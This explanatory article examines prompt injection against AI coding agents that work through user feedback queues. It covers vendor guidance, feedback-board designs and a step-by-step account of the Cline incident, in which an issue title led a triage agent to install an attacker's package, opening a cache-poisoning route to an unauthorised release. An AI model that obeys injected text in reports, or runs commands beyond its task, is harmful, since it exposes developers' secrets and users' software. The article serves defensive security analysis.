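# Treating user feedback as data, not instructions, when an AI coding agent works a review queue

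## How a stranger's text reaches a coding agent and why it can act as an order

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code and runs commands, in repeated steps, through tools. A tool is an action the surrounding software lets the model take, such as reading a file, running a command or posting a comment. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two examples. A developer can give an agent a single task or have it work through a review queue, which is a list of bug reports, issues, comments or error events. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, a workflow (an automated job that runs when something happens, such as a new issue) can start the agent with nobody present. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub code search in September 2026 returned about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's agent and about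 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's.

Outsiders can usually write to a review queue, since a bug tracker closed to users would collect few bug reports. This exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which a model follows an outsider's text as if it came from the person it works for. The standard advice is to treat user feedback as data, not instructions. How far software can do this depends on how the agent assembles the text its model reads.

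### The agent loop

The software around the model runs a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes OpenAI's version, and Anthropic documents nearly the same loop for Claude Code. With a queue of user reports, the loop runs as follows.

1. The software assembles the opening context. Context means all the text the model has in front of it at one step, whatever its origin. At the start it holds the vendor's general instructions, a description of each tool, the project's own instruction file and the developer's request, for example to go through the open reports and fix what it can.
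2. The model generates text from that context. The output is either a final answer or a request to call a tool, in this case the tool that fetches the next report.
3. The software runs the tool and appends the result to the context. The stranger's report now stands a little below the developer's request.
4. The model generates again, from everything so far. It may ask to search the code for a button that the report mentions, then to open a file, then to edit the file and run the tests. Each result goes into the context in turn.
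5. The loop ends when the model produces an answer that contains no tool call.

Text stays in the context from one step to the next. Bolin explains that in Codex the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, and that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back. If a single session handles the whole queue, a sentence from the third report can still be in the context when the agent starts on the tenth.

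When the context is nearly full, Claude Code replaces the older part with a summary, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. If a developer opened the session with a warning about strangers' text, that warning could disappear halfway through a long queue. Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in the project's instruction file, which Claude Code sends with every request.

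A worked example in Anthropic's documentation illustrates how much tool results steer the agent. In one sentence, the developer asks for a fix to the failing tests in one file. The model runs the tests and gets three failures, reads the file and its tests, makes an edit, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. The developer never said what to change, so the model worked that out from the test output and the source code. An agent that could not do this would be of little use. Tool results are therefore meant to influence the agent's next action, and prompt injection relies on that same influence.

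### One feedback item and the people who can write it

In a hypothetical web application, a customer presses the feedback button on the settings page and types a complaint. The site's software files the complaint, along with some details of the page, as one entry in the queue. That entry, with all its fields, is a feedback item. Part of it is scraped text, meaning text that software copied from the page when the customer filed the report.

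| Field | Content in the example | Who can write it |
|---|---|---|
| Comment | "The Save button does nothing" | The person who files the report |
| Page address | The address of the settings page | The site's developers, plus anyone who composed the link that the customer followed, since a link can carry extra text |
| Heading | "Account settings" | The site's developers; on other pages, users who name a project or title a post |
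| Copied page text | Form labels, a team name, a pending invitation | The developers, the customer, and any other user whose words the page displays |
| Console log | Error messages that the browser recorded | The site's code, outside scripts on the page, browser extensions, and anyone whose input an error message repeats |

The table applies when the feedback button works as designed. But the reporter's device sends the whole item to the site's server, and someone with modest technical skill can write that item by hand, with any text in any field. Unless the server checks a field against its own records, the words "Account settings" do not prove that any page had that heading.

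The copied page text can include words from people who never filed a report. Suppose an honest customer reports a broken button on a settings page, where the team name was chosen by another user. The software copies that name into the item, and a check on whether the reporter is trustworthy would not detect it.

The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, lists similar routes into coding agents: issue text, review comments, error traces, log output and fetched web pages. In one of its cases, an attacker opens an issue that contains instructions, and a developer later asks the agent to "fix issue #123". The developer's request is harmless, but the agent has to read the issue to carry it out.

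### Prompt injection and the comparison with SQL

The term prompt injection dates from 2022. Willison (2025), a software developer who has followed the problem since then, writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that he coined it for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context and named it after SQL injection. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which the user tries to trick the model into breaking its maker's rules. He finds that developers who confuse the two often dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the vendor, even though it puts their own data at risk.

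Many programs use a language called SQL to give commands to databases. If a site lets its staff look up a customer by name, the program might paste whatever they type into an SQL command. Someone who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then change the command, and may be able to read or alter the entire database. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. The database determines what the command does without using the name, so it can only compare the name with its records, whatever characters the name contains.

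Language models have no equivalent of the marked gap. A model turns its whole context into tokens (words or pieces of words, represented as numbers) and predicts the next one. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, that comparing the two is dangerous because "there is only ever 'next token'". He has noticed that web security specialists often assume the problems are alike, which can undermine the defences they choose. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

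An agent's software can label instructions and data separately without guaranteeing that the model will treat them differently. Bolin shows that Codex sends its context to OpenAI's server as a list of typed items, and that the messages among them carry a role such as system, developer or user. Tool results have their own type. This resembles a parameterised query, in which a database receives the command and the values separately and cannot execute a value by mistake. However, the server then turns the list into a single prompt for the model. The model has learned in training to respect the roles, which indicate how much weight each message should have, but it can still give a sentence more weight than its label allows.

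Willison and David C largely agree about the cause. Willison says that SQL injection has "the same underlying problem", and David C accepts that both look like a confusion of data with instructions. They differ over what readers will take from the analogy, and David C would prefer to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In a classic confused deputy attack, someone with few privileges gets a more privileged program to act on their behalf. The coding agent is such a deputy because it holds the developer's permissions and reads the stranger's text. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the harm it does. A system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may, in David C's view, be a poor place to use a language model.

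### Two meanings of "treat as data"

"Treat the feedback as data" can mean that developers tell or train the model not to obey the text, or that they build the system so that the text cannot determine which actions the agent takes. The two approaches give very different protection.

AI companies have published rules for how their models should treat such text. OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025 edition) ranks instructions by their source. Rules that nobody can override come first, then instructions from OpenAI, the developer and the user, and then weak defaults. Tool results, quoted text and anything marked as untrusted have "no authority" by default. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Claude should similarly treat instructions inside tool results, documents and search results as information, not as commands it must follow.

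Under OpenAI's ranking, a feedback item's authority depends on how it enters the context. If the agent fetches the item with a tool, it arrives as a tool result and has no authority. But some workflows paste the text of an issue straight into the prompt, and Isbarov and colleagues note that it then arrives at the user's trust level. The Model Spec treats unquoted plain text in a user message as a possible instruction from the user. So, read literally, the rules give a stranger's complaint the user's authority if a developer pastes it in without quotation marks or some other marking. A model may still guess from the content that something is wrong, and the Model Spec calls for care when the origin of an instruction is unclear.

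These documents set out how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI states in the 2025 edition that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, quotes the same admission from the edition of 29 October 2026. That edition reorganised the document around five values, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares the versions and finds the ranking "fundamentally unchanged". Training does seem to help. Isbarov and colleagues describe the most advanced models as increasingly resistant to instructions in issue text. David C also says that marking outside content as data makes an attack harder. He is warier of filters that try to block malicious text by looking for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

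The structural meaning relies on ordinary software. Anthropic's documentation describes permission rules and hooks, which are the developer's own code that runs before a tool call and can reject it. When a rule forbids a command, the command does not run, even if a stranger's text has completely misled the model. The model gets a rejection message instead. David C wants designers to put more of their effort into safeguards that do not depend on a language model's judgment.

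Structural protections can restrict some of an agent's actions or tools and leave others unrestricted. If a developer blocks all network access but lets the agent edit any source file, the text of a feedback item cannot make the agent contact an outside server, but it can still influence which line of code the agent changes. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox, which restricts file and network access, applies only to the command-line tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that the user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

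David C also reports a stricter principle, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever supplied the text it is processing. This is plausible for an assistant that sorts email but awkward for a coding agent. The customer who reported the Save button has no right to read the source code, let alone change it, so an agent with only the customer's privileges could read the complaint but not act on it.

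### A request without authority

Most of the untrusted text that a model reads shouldn't contain requests. If an agent opens a web page to check how a function works and finds an instruction to delete a file, it can ignore the instruction and lose nothing. Bug reports are harder to handle because the request is the useful part. Any developer would read "The Save button does nothing" as a request to fix the button.

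The solution is to separate what a comment asks for from the authority to act on it. Anthropic's constitution says that if a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but should take into account that the email contains them when deciding how to carry out the wishes of its principals, the people it acts for. In the invented case, the developer is the principal, and the comment is evidence that a button is broken. The developer's standing request to fix reported faults gives the agent a reason to act on that evidence and limits what it may do. The agent may look for the fault, change the code behind the button and run the tests. If the comment had also asked for a copy of the server's configuration, the agent would have no reason to supply it, because the developer never asked for anything of the kind.

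Real reports will often fall in between. A customer might write that saving fails because the password rule is too strict, and suggest removing the rule. The suggestion is on topic and may be right about the cause. Plenty of honest customers write like this, but an attacker who wanted weaker passwords could send the same sentence. A filter that looks for instructions is not much use, since nearly every bug report contains some. The agent has to judge what the developer would want, even though the developer may never have thought about it.

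OpenAI's ranking leaves this question open. Tool results have no authority unless a higher-level instruction "delegates authority" to them. An order to work through a queue presumably delegates some authority, but how much is unspecified. In one Model Spec example, a user tells the model to follow the instructions on an internal company page, which an attacker has altered to call for turning off two-factor authentication and giving outside accounts administrator rights. OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask the user whether these steps are intended.

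That answer is sensible, but it works only when a request looks suspicious and someone is available to reply. An agent that works through reports overnight has nobody to ask. Asking about everything doesn't solve the problem either, because OpenAI observes that too many confirmations can train people to approve without looking. OWASP adds that many developers already run coding agents with automatic approval switched on. The Model Spec's more promising suggestion is a written scope, agreed in advance, that lists the allowed tools, a time limit and a maximum cost in a form that the platform can check and enforce. The developer's authority would then be set out in a record that the feedback item cannot change, provided that software enforces the record rather than just showing it to the model.

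### Willison's three conditions for a leak

Prompt injection does not always cause harm. Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can send data out. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. One of his examples is a set of GitHub tools that met all three conditions. The tools could read private code as well as public issues, which anyone can file. They could also open pull requests (proposed changes to a project), which could leak the private code.

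A coding agent on a review queue meets the second condition by design, so preventing leaks has to depend on the other two. Keeping private data from the agent is difficult when its job is to repair private code. An open-source project has no source code to hide, but the machine or workflow in which the agent runs often holds passwords, keys or access tokens. Isbarov and colleagues point out that agents in GitHub workflows have an access token for the project and can post comments that every contributor can see.

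An agent may still meet the third condition, being able to send data out, after a developer removes its tools for writing email and uploading files. If it can load a web address, it can put private text into the address itself, and OpenAI notes that the attacker then reads it in the logs of the server that receives the request. This can happen in the background, when the software loads an image or previews a link. The agent's normal output can also expose data. If it replies to a public bug report, the stranger who wrote the report can read the reply.

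Willison doubts that filters can replace breaking up the combination, and considers a product that stops 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. His conditions apply to data theft, however. An agent with nothing private to reveal can still damage a project if it can change the code or start a release. In the compromise of the coding agent Cline, an issue title alone set off a chain of events that ended in an unauthorised release.

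## Feedback boards that hand user reports to coding agents

Some feedback tools now pass a user's report to a coding agent without a developer rewriting it first. AgentsRoom's *A Feedback Board for AI Agents* describes a desktop application with an online board where users report faults and the developer starts agents to work on them. Loopback, an open-source tool by Dikshant Joshi, lets developers pin comments to a running app and queues the comments for their agents. technicalstrat's *The Autonomous Feedback Loop* describes a pipeline that sorts users' reports and automatically starts agents on some of them. That write-up is unsigned, undated and contains no measurements, so it is useful only as an example of a design.

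| | AgentsRoom | Loopback | technicalstrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What reaches the model | Title, description, page address, browser, selected page text, later messages from the reporter | Title, description, page element, console lines, network calls, failed responses, comments | The report with personal data removed, plus another agent's summary of it |
| Who can write it | Anyone, anyone with the link, or invited people only, as the developer chooses | The developer, anything else that can reach the intake address, and any error feed the developer connects | Users of the app, up to a daily quota |
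| Where a person intervenes | Starting the agent and reviewing its change | Telling an agent to work through the queue | Approving unclear reports and merging every change |
| What the agent may do | Edit code in the project on the developer's machine | Claim items, edit code, mark its own work as fixed or verified | Edit code in a separate branch, run tests, open a pull request |

### The case for using reports unedited

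The builders of these boards mainly want to save work. In an example from AgentsRoom, a user reports that the export button does nothing in Safari. The developer rewrites the message as a ticket with file paths and steps to reproduce the fault, then later rewrites it again as a prompt for the agent. A good report already says what the user expected, what happened, and on which page and browser. The user also saw the fault, which the developer may not have. AgentsRoom calls the rewriting "pure loss" for a team of one to five people.

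Rewriting can also lose information. In *How I Gave My Clients a Direct Line Into My App's Backlog*, another developer describes losing something about half the time when turning chat messages, emails and calls into tickets. Usero's *Report bugs on any website* advertises a browser extension that turns reports into pull requests. Usero's own figure is a 96% success rate on targeted bugs such as typos, broken links and visual glitches, which are easy to fix.

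AgentsRoom accepts that the argument has limits. On a large team, turning a request into a specification is a real and valuable job. AgentsRoom's *Client driven* adds that the cleanup is worthwhile "when the interpretation matters". If a report is only one line long and has no steps to reproduce the fault, the agent may confidently do the wrong thing.

All this makes a good case that the user's words contain useful information. But when a developer rewrites a report, the agent's prompt consists of the developer's words, and the time savings don't account for that side effect. If a complaint about a dead button also contained an order to the agent, a developer who retyped the complaint would probably drop the order, even without recognising it as an attack. A board that passes on the report unchanged gives the agent both the complaint and the order.

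### AgentsRoom and the decision to start an agent

Suppose a customer reports the broken Save button from the earlier example through AgentsRoom's browser extension. According to AgentsRoom's *AI Dev Remote Control (Chrome companion)*, the customer clicks the faulty element, types what is wrong and sends the report. They don't need an account if the developer has shared a public board. The extension attaches the element, the page address and an optional screenshot. If the customer selects text on the page instead, the extension copies it into the description, according to AgentsRoom's *Remote public backlog*. The description field then contains both the customer's own words and text copied from the page, and its name doesn't distinguish between them.

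The ticket appears on the developer's board. When the developer drags it into the column for active work, an agent starts with the ticket as its brief. The brief includes any conversation with the customer since the report, so the customer can add to it after the developer first reads the ticket.

The drag acts as a triage gate, where a person must approve a feedback item before an agent may act on it. The gate exists because AgentsRoom considers fully automatic execution of whatever a stranger writes "a security hole". A person must also review the agent's changes before merging them, and AgentsRoom considers a stranger's ticket a reason to review more strictly.

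Both steps depend on what the person notices, and AgentsRoom's marketing encourages speed. In one of its timelines, a client reports a bug at 9pm, the agent fixes it by 9:10, and the developer reviews the fix at 9:15 and closes the ticket at 9:16. AgentsRoom's *Feedback driven* suggests sorting the board by votes every morning or every Monday and starting agents on the top tickets. Since each email address gets one vote per ticket, someone with several addresses could push a ticket towards the top.

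The product can also start an agent without the drag. AgentsRoom's *Triggers* describes agents that start when an outside service reports an event, such as a new GitHub issue or an alert from Sentry, which collects errors from running applications. The developer can include the event's title and body in the agent's prompt. AgentsRoom checks a signature on each message, and can ignore events of the wrong kind or limit how often agents start. The signature proves that GitHub sent the message, but not that the person who opened the issue is trustworthy.

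Agents can also trigger work by other agents. In AgentsRoom's *Task management*, when an agent moves a ticket into a column that has its own prompt, that prompt runs in the background. The default limit is ten such runs per ticket in 24 hours, which prevents endless loops but doesn't check the ticket's text. An agent misled by one ticket might therefore start work on another that no person has approved.

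AgentsRoom's *Scheduled Tasks* lets the developer switch off approval prompts for a single task that runs at night. Claude Code is stricter by default when a script starts it. Anthropic says recent versions then deny any action that needs approval, unless the developer has allowed it in advance or chosen a different permission mode.

None of this is hidden, and the developer has to set up the triggers and schedules. But a developer who connects a public issue tracker to a trigger and lets the agent edit code without asking for approval has built roughly what AgentsRoom warns against.

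### Loopback and the limits of a local queue

Loopback is meant for developers testing an app on their own machine. Drio's directory entry *loopback MCP server* lists version 0.9.4, updated on 2 August 2026. A small script adds a feedback button to the app. If the app's Save button does nothing, for example, the developer clicks it in pin mode and writes a comment. The script attaches the Save button's HTML, a selector (a short code that locates the button in the page), the latest 15 console lines and the latest 15 network calls. For failed calls, it adds up to 2 kilobytes of the server's response.

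These extra fields can be more useful to the agent than the comment. In Loopback's demonstration app, a contact form looks broken, but the fault is on the server. The agent can tell this from the attached error response, but not from a comment that the button doesn't work.

The developer then tells Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI to work through the project's queue. The agent connects to the queue over the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. It lists the open items, most severe first, and claims one. It then reads everything attached to that item, changes the code, records the commit or pull request and marks the item as fixed.

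Claiming an item stops two agents from working on the same fault. An agent can claim an item that nobody has looked at yet, so claiming does not serve as triage. An agent can also mark its own fix as verified, which turns the pin on the page green. Any approval of individual actions or changes has to come from the agent's permission settings and the project's merge rules.

This is reasonable when developers work on their own comments, since the reporter is also the person the agent works for, but public boards are different. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents on public channels are more exposed to untrusted input. Even a queue that runs locally may contain text from elsewhere.

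Loopback's widget does not work on deployed public sites because Chrome, since version 142, has blocked public pages from contacting programs on the visitor's machine. For those sites, Loopback recommends feeding in errors from Sentry and data from PostHog, an analytics service. Strangers' text can then enter the same queue as the developer's comments. An agent can filter items by their source field, but whoever submits an item fills in that field.

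Reports can also come in from other websites, because the widget has to submit them to the intake address from whatever page it runs on. Loopback warns that every page open in the developer's browser can reach a port on the machine, so "localhost" (the machine's own address) is not the trust boundary. Chrome's block helps. If the developer opens Loopback to other devices on the network, the server requires a token to read full items or change them, but it still accepts new ones without a token, up to 60 a minute from each sending address.

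According to Loopback, an outsider on the network "can file noise, not read or change anything". That is true of the queue itself, but the agent that later reads the noise can change code, so the outsider may be able to do through the agent what the server blocks them from doing directly.

The captured responses can also expose private data. According to Loopback, they routinely contain authentication headers, which can include access tokens, so it withholds them from other websites. But the agent reads the full item, so even an honest report can give it access to private data, the first of Willison's three conditions for a leak.

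### The redactor as a trust boundary

In technicalstrat's pipeline, the Save button report comes from a form inside the app. Software then handles it in this order:

1. A redactor, an ordinary program with no language model, replaces email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers, identifiers, IP addresses, percentages and amounts of money with placeholders.
2. A keyword classifier scores the title and description. Reports that look like code bugs or requests for code features can go to an agent without approval, while opinions, questions and unclear reports wait for a person.
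3. A scheduled job starts an agent in a sandbox, with credentials that work only in the development environment.
4. The agent changes the code in its own branch, runs the tests and opens a pull request.
5. A person decides whether to merge it.

technicalstrat calls the redactor the trust boundary and argues that everything after it "gets to be reckless because the input has already been sanitized". This confuses privacy with security. The redactor does protect the reporter, for example by keeping a phone number out of a public pull request. But it looks for patterns that indicate personal data, and an instruction need not contain any. The customer's earlier suggestion to remove the password rule would pass through word for word.

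Redaction might incidentally hinder an attacker. If a report told the agent to send a file to an email address, the agent would see a placeholder instead of the address. But an attacker doesn't need an address if they want to weaken the code or can read the agent's pull requests, which technicalstrat describes as public by default.

Honest reports can also lose information. If a customer complains that a discount shows as 15% when it should be 10%, the agent receives the complaint with both figures replaced. The builders' argument for keeping the user's words is strong in this case because those figures describe the bug.

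GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* describes one tool that scans for prompt injection and a separate one that redacts secrets (passwords, keys and access tokens). Scanning can fail. In one example attack, the scan misses instructions in a merge request (GitLab's name for a pull request), and the agent posts a developer's private keys as a review comment.

The classifier sorts reports by the kind of work they call for, so it doesn't fill the gap. A malicious report that reads like an ordinary bug can go straight to an agent, while a vague but honest complaint waits for approval. The approval step may therefore stop more reports from confused customers than from attackers.

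Better protection comes later in the pipeline, from two limits that don't depend on the model's judgment. The agent has no production credentials, and the code-hosting service blocks merging its branch until the tests pass and at least one person has reviewed the change. technicalstrat also caps daily and concurrent runs and provides a switch that stops new automatic starts. However, a person merges the change only after the agent has read files and run commands, and the write-up describes no limit on the sandbox's network access.

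### From the reading pass to the writing pass

Before an agent edits anything, technicalstrat has a separate agent with read-only access read every submission. This agent produces a short structured summary of what the report means, which parts of the app it probably concerns and what kind of impact it has. The summary appears in the administrator's queue and in the prompt for the agent that makes the edits.

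The stated reason for the split is cost, since reading is much cheaper than writing and testing code. The split also improves security, because the reading agent cannot change a file or open a pull request even if a report misleads it.

The customer's complaint about the password rule can still influence the writing agent through the summary. Even an accurate summary would mention removing the rule, and the writing agent would read this in text from another part of its own system. A careless summary might list the removal as the recommended fix, with no sign that the idea came from a stranger.

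The security company SPLX saw something similar when it tested LangManus, an open-source system in which several agents divide up a task. Text from a public web page became an internal directive, and SPLX concluded that untrusted input can "influence every downstream agent". This was a vendor's test of a research system, so it shows that outside text can become an instruction to agents, but not how often that would happen with a bug report.

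In technicalstrat's design, an attacker's text can reach the writing agent without going through the summary, because the redacted report is also in that agent's prompt. Even if a designer left the report out, a reading agent that writes free text could still repeat or paraphrase the attacker's text in its summary.

A stricter design would let the reading agent only choose from fixed lists, such as the app's pages and a set of common faults. An attacker could still cause a wrong choice, but could not pass a sentence to the writing agent. However, this design would lose important details about unusual bugs. For example, the writing agent would be told that saving fails on the settings page, but not that it fails only after the customer changes the team name. A milder restriction of the same kind is to use copied page text only to search the code.

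The summary also affects the person who approves unclear reports. technicalstrat expects an administrator to get through twelve summaries a minute. The administrator sees the redacted report by default and has to click to reveal the original. If the report has distorted the summary, the administrator may approve the distorted version.

In AgentsRoom's optional *Ticket scoping* step, an agent reads the code and builds a mockup of the requested change without writing to the project or starting the task. The developer can quickly see from the mockup whether a new button is in the right place, but a change to the server's password rule might not be visible.

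A developer can also give a column on the AgentsRoom board a planning prompt, and the wording suggested in AgentsRoom's *Task management* ends with "No code yet." A misled model might ignore that instruction. When the plan is ready, the developer can drag the ticket to a later column and keep the same agent, so that it writes code with the plan already in its context. That context can also still contain the stranger's report, and the agent has now been told to edit.

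## The Cline incident, in which an issue title led to an unauthorised release

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers use in a code editor or from the command line. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow in which another agent, Anthropic's Claude, read each new issue in Cline's GitHub repository and responded to it. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) described how a stranger could use this workflow to steal the credentials for publishing Cline. On 17 February 2026 an unknown person used one of those credentials to publish an unauthorised version.

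### The triage job

Anyone with a GitHub account could start the triage job by opening an issue. The workflow pasted the issue's title straight into Claude's prompt, and Claude could run commands, edit files and load web pages. The workflow didn't screen issues first, because the job was meant to give a first response before a maintainer had to.

Khan tested the flaw on a copy of the repository, using his own key for Anthropic's service. His issue title told the agent to install a package that he controlled. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, installed it in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many he made. A package can run its own setup code during installation, so the model had no chance to inspect that code first. Developers routinely install packages, so the command alone probably gave the model little reason to stop.

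An attacker who repeated this on the real repository could run any program inside the triage job. That access may have seemed to be of little value. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that the job ran on a temporary machine, with a repository token that could read code and write to issues but could not change code. The code was already public, and the only secret Khan found directly within reach was Cline's key for Anthropic's service.

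### A cache that two jobs shared

GitHub lets workflows save files in a cache and restore them in later runs, so that a project like Cline doesn't have to download the many third-party packages it relies on for every build. The triage job didn't need the cache, but GitHub gave it access anyway. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), every workflow before June 2026 received a token that could read and write to the cache. Because the triage job ran on the repository's default branch, the main line of the code, it shared a cache with Cline's nightly release job.

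The nightly job built a preview version of Cline and published it at about 2am UTC. It restored packages from the cache, and it held the secrets for publishing. Khan describes how an attacker could get from one job to the other:

1. The issue title gets the triage agent to run the attacker's program.
2. The program replaces saved packages in the shared cache with altered ones.
3. The nightly job restores the altered packages on its next run, and the attacker's code runs inside that job.
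4. The code sends the publishing secrets to the attacker.

GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite a saved entry, but Khan knew how to make it discard the genuine entries first. A change to GitHub's storage rules in November 2025 had cut the time this took from as much as a day to a few minutes. Khan had also released an open-source research tool that automated the whole step.

The language model is involved only in the first of these steps. The rest is an ordinary attack on a build system, and training a model to resist prompt injection would not stop it once the attacker's program is running.

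Someone who reviewed the triage job's permissions would have seen a token that could do little except write on issues. By Willison's conditions for a leak, the job had only one key that could leak. The publishing secrets belonged to a different job, and the triage agent never had them in its context. But a program the agent ran could write to storage from which the other job loaded code without checking it. What an agent can affect therefore includes any storage it shares with a more privileged job, even if its own task never uses that storage. A shared folder of build output would create the same problem if a release job loaded its contents without checking them.

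### Nightly secrets that worked for production

The job that published Cline's production releases did not use the cache. Cline also told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, and that this had helped reduce the exposure. But an attacker with the nightly secrets did not need the production job.

Cline's nightly publishing tokens could also publish production releases on the VS Code Marketplace, OpenVSX and npm. The first two, which carried Cline's editor extension, tie a token to the publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline used the same publisher for its nightly and production extensions. npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, allows a token limited to one package, but Cline released the nightly and production versions of its command-line program under the same package name.

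The maintainer approval step didn't prevent the unauthorised release because it was part of Cline's own workflow, and npm didn't enforce it. Anyone who held the npm token could publish from their own computer.

### Khan's report and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He emailed a Cline developer a week later, messaged the chief executive on 18 January, and emailed the security address again on 7 February. He received only a ticket number in response, and he published his findings on 9 February.

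Cline says it removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. It also stopped using the cache in its publishing workflows and began to replace its secrets. The replacement worked for the two extension stores, but for npm, someone deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline checked the result on npm's management page for the organisation, which showed zero active tokens because it didn't list the exposed one.

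On 10 February Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX that still worked. He passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced every publishing credential and that an audit of all releases since 21 December had found nothing unauthorised.

The audit result was probably correct, but it could not resolve the question raised in the email, because inspecting past releases doesn't reveal a stolen token that the thief has yet to use. Trying the old token would have shown that it still worked. Cline now requires staff to test the actual credential rather than rely on a dashboard alone.

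### Version 2.3.0

At 3:26am Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the npm token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline later compared the package with the previous version and found that the program itself was byte-for-byte identical. Apart from the version number, the only change was a line that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands and open files on its user's machine. Cline published a clean version at 11:23am and marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30am, about eight hours after its release. Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected.

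The usual estimate of about 4,000 downloads comes from *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), published by StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm releases. It looks plausible, since *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026), from the security company Endor Labs, counts 418,545 downloads of the package over the 30 days to 17 February, an average of roughly 4,650 every eight hours. The number of people affected was presumably lower, because automated builds also download packages. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Microsoft's security team as having seen a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

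Likhith and Plate disagree about the danger. Likhith calls OpenClaw a "persistent foothold" because it can run as a background service with access to the user's keys and files. Plate points out that version 2.3.0 installed OpenClaw without installing or starting that service, and says the attack has "more the character of a prank". Plate's view of the harm done fits the package's contents better, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish almost anything. Until 9 February, a thief with the nightly secrets could also have published Cline's editor extension, which Cline says has 5 million installs. Cline's audit found no sign that anyone did.

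### How the actor probably got in

Cline has confirmed the flaw, the unauthorised release and the token that stayed active. Khan's tests on a copy of the repository show that an issue title could make the agent run a stranger's program. He didn't try the later steps against Cline itself, although he says the cache technique had worked in other cases he reported.

Accounts of how the actor obtained the token are inferences. Cline's post-mortem explains how an attacker could have moved from an issue title to the release job, but does not state that this attacker did. When Khan published, he thought it was unclear whether the triage job had been the initial entry point, though he called it "the most obvious path". *Incident 1680* in the AI Incident Database uses the phrase "reportedly exploited".

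Others are more certain. The Hacker News reports that nobody knows who was behind the release, but also says that Khan's chain of events "is exactly what happened". The security company Snyk, which has a partnership with Cline, writes in *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. Cline had removed the workflow by then, so if the actor did steal the token through the triage agent, the theft must have happened before 9 February, and only the release came later.

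The best evidence for that route is a deleted issue that Michael Bargury recovered from a public archive of GitHub activity and describes in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026). An account whose name resembled that of GitHub's own automation opened the issue on Cline's repository on 28 January (UTC). Its title was an instruction for the agent to install a package. The account closed the issue about five minutes later, and opened and closed more test issues over the next three days.

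Khan had separately noticed strange failures in Cline's nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February. They matched the traces his own research tool leaves when it malfunctions. These signs of tampering appeared within days after an injection attempt, as one would expect if the actor had used Khan's route.

The recovered issue is 12 days older than Khan's article, so the actor must have learned the method elsewhere. Khan had reported the flaw privately, but he had run his tests on a public copy of Cline's repository, where anyone could read his trial issues from 2 January onwards. Bargury thinks the actor found them there.

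The archived issue shows what the actor tried, but not whether the agent obeyed or who used the token three weeks later. Bargury nevertheless writes with high confidence that the same account stole the credentials and published version 2.3.0. He investigated with the help of an AI agent, but a table in the *Claude Code transcript* (2026) gives only low confidence to the link between the account and the release, with the comment "No direct evidence". An earlier draft of that table suggested, with medium confidence, that the account belonged to Khan, who then denied it.

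The low rating seems right for the identity of the publisher. The triage agent is still the most likely way in, but the evidence is circumstantial. In its letter to Khan, Cline mentions bots that reviewed pull requests as well as issues, so there may have been a second route. Neither Cline nor Bargury cites a log of the agent following the instruction.

### Khan's three changes and the links they break

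Khan's article recommended three changes, each aimed at a different part of the chain.

| Change | Link it breaks | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the triage agent's tools for running general commands and changing files | From the issue title to a program running in the triage job | Mislead the agent about the issue and influence its reply |
| Stop restoring cached files in jobs that hold publishing secrets | From the triage job to the nightly release job | Run programs in the triage job and take the key for Anthropic's service |
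| Publish nightly versions under separate names, with their own publisher and secrets | From the nightly secrets to production releases | Publish a harmful nightly version |

Khan would have limited the triage agent to reading files and using the few GitHub commands it needed. Without a tool to run the attacker's program, a misled agent could not have reached the cache. Cline now agrees, calling shell access for a model that reads untrusted input "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". It says any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell.

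Even if the attacker reached the cache by some route other than the triage agent, the second change would have kept the altered packages out of the release, because the release job would have ignored the cache. It adds a few minutes to each build, which Khan considers worthwhile for a trustworthy release. The documentation for CodeQL, GitHub's code-scanning tool, also advises against caching in release workflows.

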